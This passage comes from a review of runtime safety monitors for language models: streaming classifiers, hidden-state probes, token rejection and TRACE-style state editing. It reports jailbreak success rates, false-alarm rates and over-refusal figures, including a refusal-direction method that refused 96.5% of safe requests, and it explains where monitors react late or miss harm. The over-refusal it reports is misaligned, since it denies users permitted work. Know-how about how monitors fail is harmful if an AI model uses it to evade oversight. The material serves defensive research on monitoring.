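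A simpler method gives every partial response the label of the finished one. Kavumba and colleagues argue that this wrongly marks ordinary openings such as "The" as unsafe when they occur in a harmful response. But the same openings occur in safe responses, so a classifier trained on enough varied data should learn that they are weak evidence of harm. Sampling continuations mainly makes the labels less noisy.

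According to Kavumba and colleagues, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers use the simpler labels and also train on partial outputs. Anthropic has not released them, so the researchers could not include them in the comparison. The results for the methods in this section come from benchmarks, which can't show how often a live service would interrupt its users.

### Monitoring the model's internal states

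A monitor can use the hidden states the model has already computed instead of rereading the text. *AERIC* (2026) combines three linear scores with 387 trained parameters in total. The first predicts whether harmful text will begin within a set number of tokens, using Li and colleagues' labels. The second lowers the combined score when there are signs of a safe or supportive reply. The third, trained on pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt, compares the current hidden state with that of the prompt. A moving average smooths the combined score so that one odd token is less likely to trigger a warning.

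When its threshold was set to allow false alarms on at most 10% of safe calibration examples, the monitor flagged 57.5% of Qwen3-8B's replies to one set of harmful requests within eight tokens and 64.4% within 64 tokens. It increased generation time by 2.3%, compared with 79.4% for a text monitor with 4 billion parameters.

Nearly 90% of those warnings came in the first eight tokens, which suggests that the monitor was responding largely to the request. The test also counted every flagged reply, whether or not it was harmful. Some warnings may have interrupted refusals, so this is weaker evidence of forecasting than it appears.

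*Sanitize Your Responses* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor based on Levelt's account of how speakers check and repair their speech. A small classifier reads the hidden state at every token and averages its scores over a short window. The software holds back the most recent tokens, which work a little like inner speech because they can be dropped before anyone reads them. If the average score passes a threshold, the software deletes these tokens, inserts an instruction to repair the response, and makes the model continue from the text the user has already seen.

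The classifier was about 97% accurate and usually reacted within ten tokens. In one test, users tried to make four models infer personal details about the writers of online comments. The models' average accuracy fell from 45% to 3%, while their scores in ordinary conversation barely changed. Fu and colleagues tested only leaks of private information, so the monitor may not do as well on other kinds of harm.

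### Changing course without stopping

Einbinder and colleagues' method checks each candidate token before adding it to the response. A small network reads the hidden state and estimates V, the probability that the finished response will be safe. If V is below a threshold c, the method rejects the candidate and tries another. If every candidate in a batch fails, it keeps the one with the highest V.

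The martingale rule limits how often the software intervenes needlessly. Among responses that will end safely, the odds of harm, (1 − V)/V, neither rise nor fall on average. The chance that they ever reach n times their starting value is therefore at most 1/n. Suppose a request starts with V = 0.95, so the odds of harm are 1 to 19. With c = 0.5, the software intervenes when the odds pass 1 to 1, a 19-fold rise, which can happen in at most 5.3% of safe responses. With c = 0.8, a 4.75-fold rise is enough, so the limit is 21%.

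The proof requires the true V, but the network only estimates it, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using a separate sample of safe responses. On one dataset, the share of harmless responses rose from 84% to 93.5% with a setting that allowed interventions in 45% of responses that would have been safe anyway. On another, it rose from 76% to 93.5% with a setting that allowed up to 85%. These intervention rates are high, but a needless intervention may replace only a few words and still leave the user with a useful answer.

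*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) edits a model's hidden states instead of rejecting tokens. It first learns 800 recurring patterns in the hidden states, then matches each new token's state to the nearest pattern. A pattern counts as harmful if it occurs in harmful training responses more often than average. When a token's state matches a harmful pattern, TRACE rotates that state towards the nearest harmless pattern, and the next token depends on the edited state.

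The table shows the effect on requests that had led to harmful responses, and on refusals of requests that had led to safe responses.

| Model and test set | Attack success (%), unedited | Edited | Refusals of originally safe requests (%), unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WildGuard | 87.3 | 30.6 | 24.8 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, S-Eval | 63.4 | 6.2 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | 85.4 | 59.2 | 30.7 | 31.3 |
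| Llama-3.1-8B, S-Eval | 76.6 | 11.0 | 84.8 | 85.6 |
| InternLM3-8B, WildGuard | 84.1 | 43.5 | 23.3 | 23.4 |
| InternLM3-8B, S-Eval | 79.5 | 24.9 | 50.2 | 51.4 |

Adding a refusal direction at every token, as other researchers do, reduced attack success to 0% in all six settings, but it also made Qwen refuse 96.5% of the originally safe WildGuard requests. TRACE is far more selective, though on Qwen and WildGuard it still changed about 63% of the tokens in responses to harmful requests and 11% in responses to the other requests. Garg and colleagues warn that some of the fall in attack success may come from less fluent or more repetitive text. In three of the six settings, the text failed to meet one of their quality limits.

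A separate detector in TRACE decides when to warn. It learned only from labels for whole responses, and combines a risk q at each token into a total:

R(t) = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − q_t)

The detector's cumulative risk score can never fall, so a constant risk of 0.5% per token would take it past the threshold of 0.5 after 139 tokens, even if nothing harmful appeared. False alarm rates ranged from 2.7% to 8.1% across the six settings, and on S-Eval most false alarms came in the longest fifth of the responses. With InternLM3 on WildGuard, the detector caught 87.0% of harmful responses, typically 17% of the way through.

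### When to check

A monitor must either act early or wait for more evidence. In an invented example, a service produces 10,000 harmless responses and 100 harmful ones. Each response is 400 tokens long, and in the harmful ones everything after token 50 is harmful. The operator checks each response once and sets the threshold so that the check catches 90 of the 100 harmful responses.

| Position of check | Harmful tokens shown in total | Harmless responses stopped | Share of stops that were justified (%) |
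|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,500 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 100 | 8,000 | 100 | 47 |
| 300 | 26,000 | 20 | 82 |

The ten missed responses account for 3,500 harmful tokens in every row. Moving the check from token 300 to token 100 prevents another 18,000 harmful tokens and stops 80 more harmless responses. Moving it from token 100 to token 20 prevents only 4,500 more harmful tokens and stops another 900 harmless responses.

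A better monitor would improve every row, but H(t) limits how accurate any monitor can be at token 20. Checking more often doesn't solve the problem either, because false alarms add up. Ten independent checks that each stop 1% of harmless responses would together stop nearly 10%.

Delaying the display of text helps more. If the service shows each token 50 tokens late, the check at token 100 happens before the user has seen anything harmful. This cuts total exposure from 8,000 tokens to 3,500 without stopping any more harmless responses. At 50 tokens per second, the delay is about a second. Redirecting a response also makes early action less disruptive, because a false alarm then changes the answer instead of ending it.

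### A stable course that can still change

After 500 tokens of harmful text, a response is already harmful, and only the rest of it can still change. At that point, Gemma-2-9b-it almost never refused on its own, but it refused 79 to 94% of the time when a few header tokens were inserted. The harmful text was the same in both cases, and the header contains no warning about it.

The header may work by in effect ending the old response and starting a new one. If so, the model refuses because it has reached a position where it learned to refuse, rather than because it is reversing course partway through an answer. The refusal still shows that harmful text doesn't destroy the model's ability to refuse, but it doesn't show that the model could turn back within the same answer.

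Fu and colleagues' repairs come closer to redirecting a response partway through, since the model has to continue from its own earlier words, but they usually begin within ten tokens. TRACE and Einbinder and colleagues' method can also act from the first token, so their overall success rates don't show how well they would work later in a response. Switching on TRACE's edits only after several hundred harmful tokens would test this more directly.
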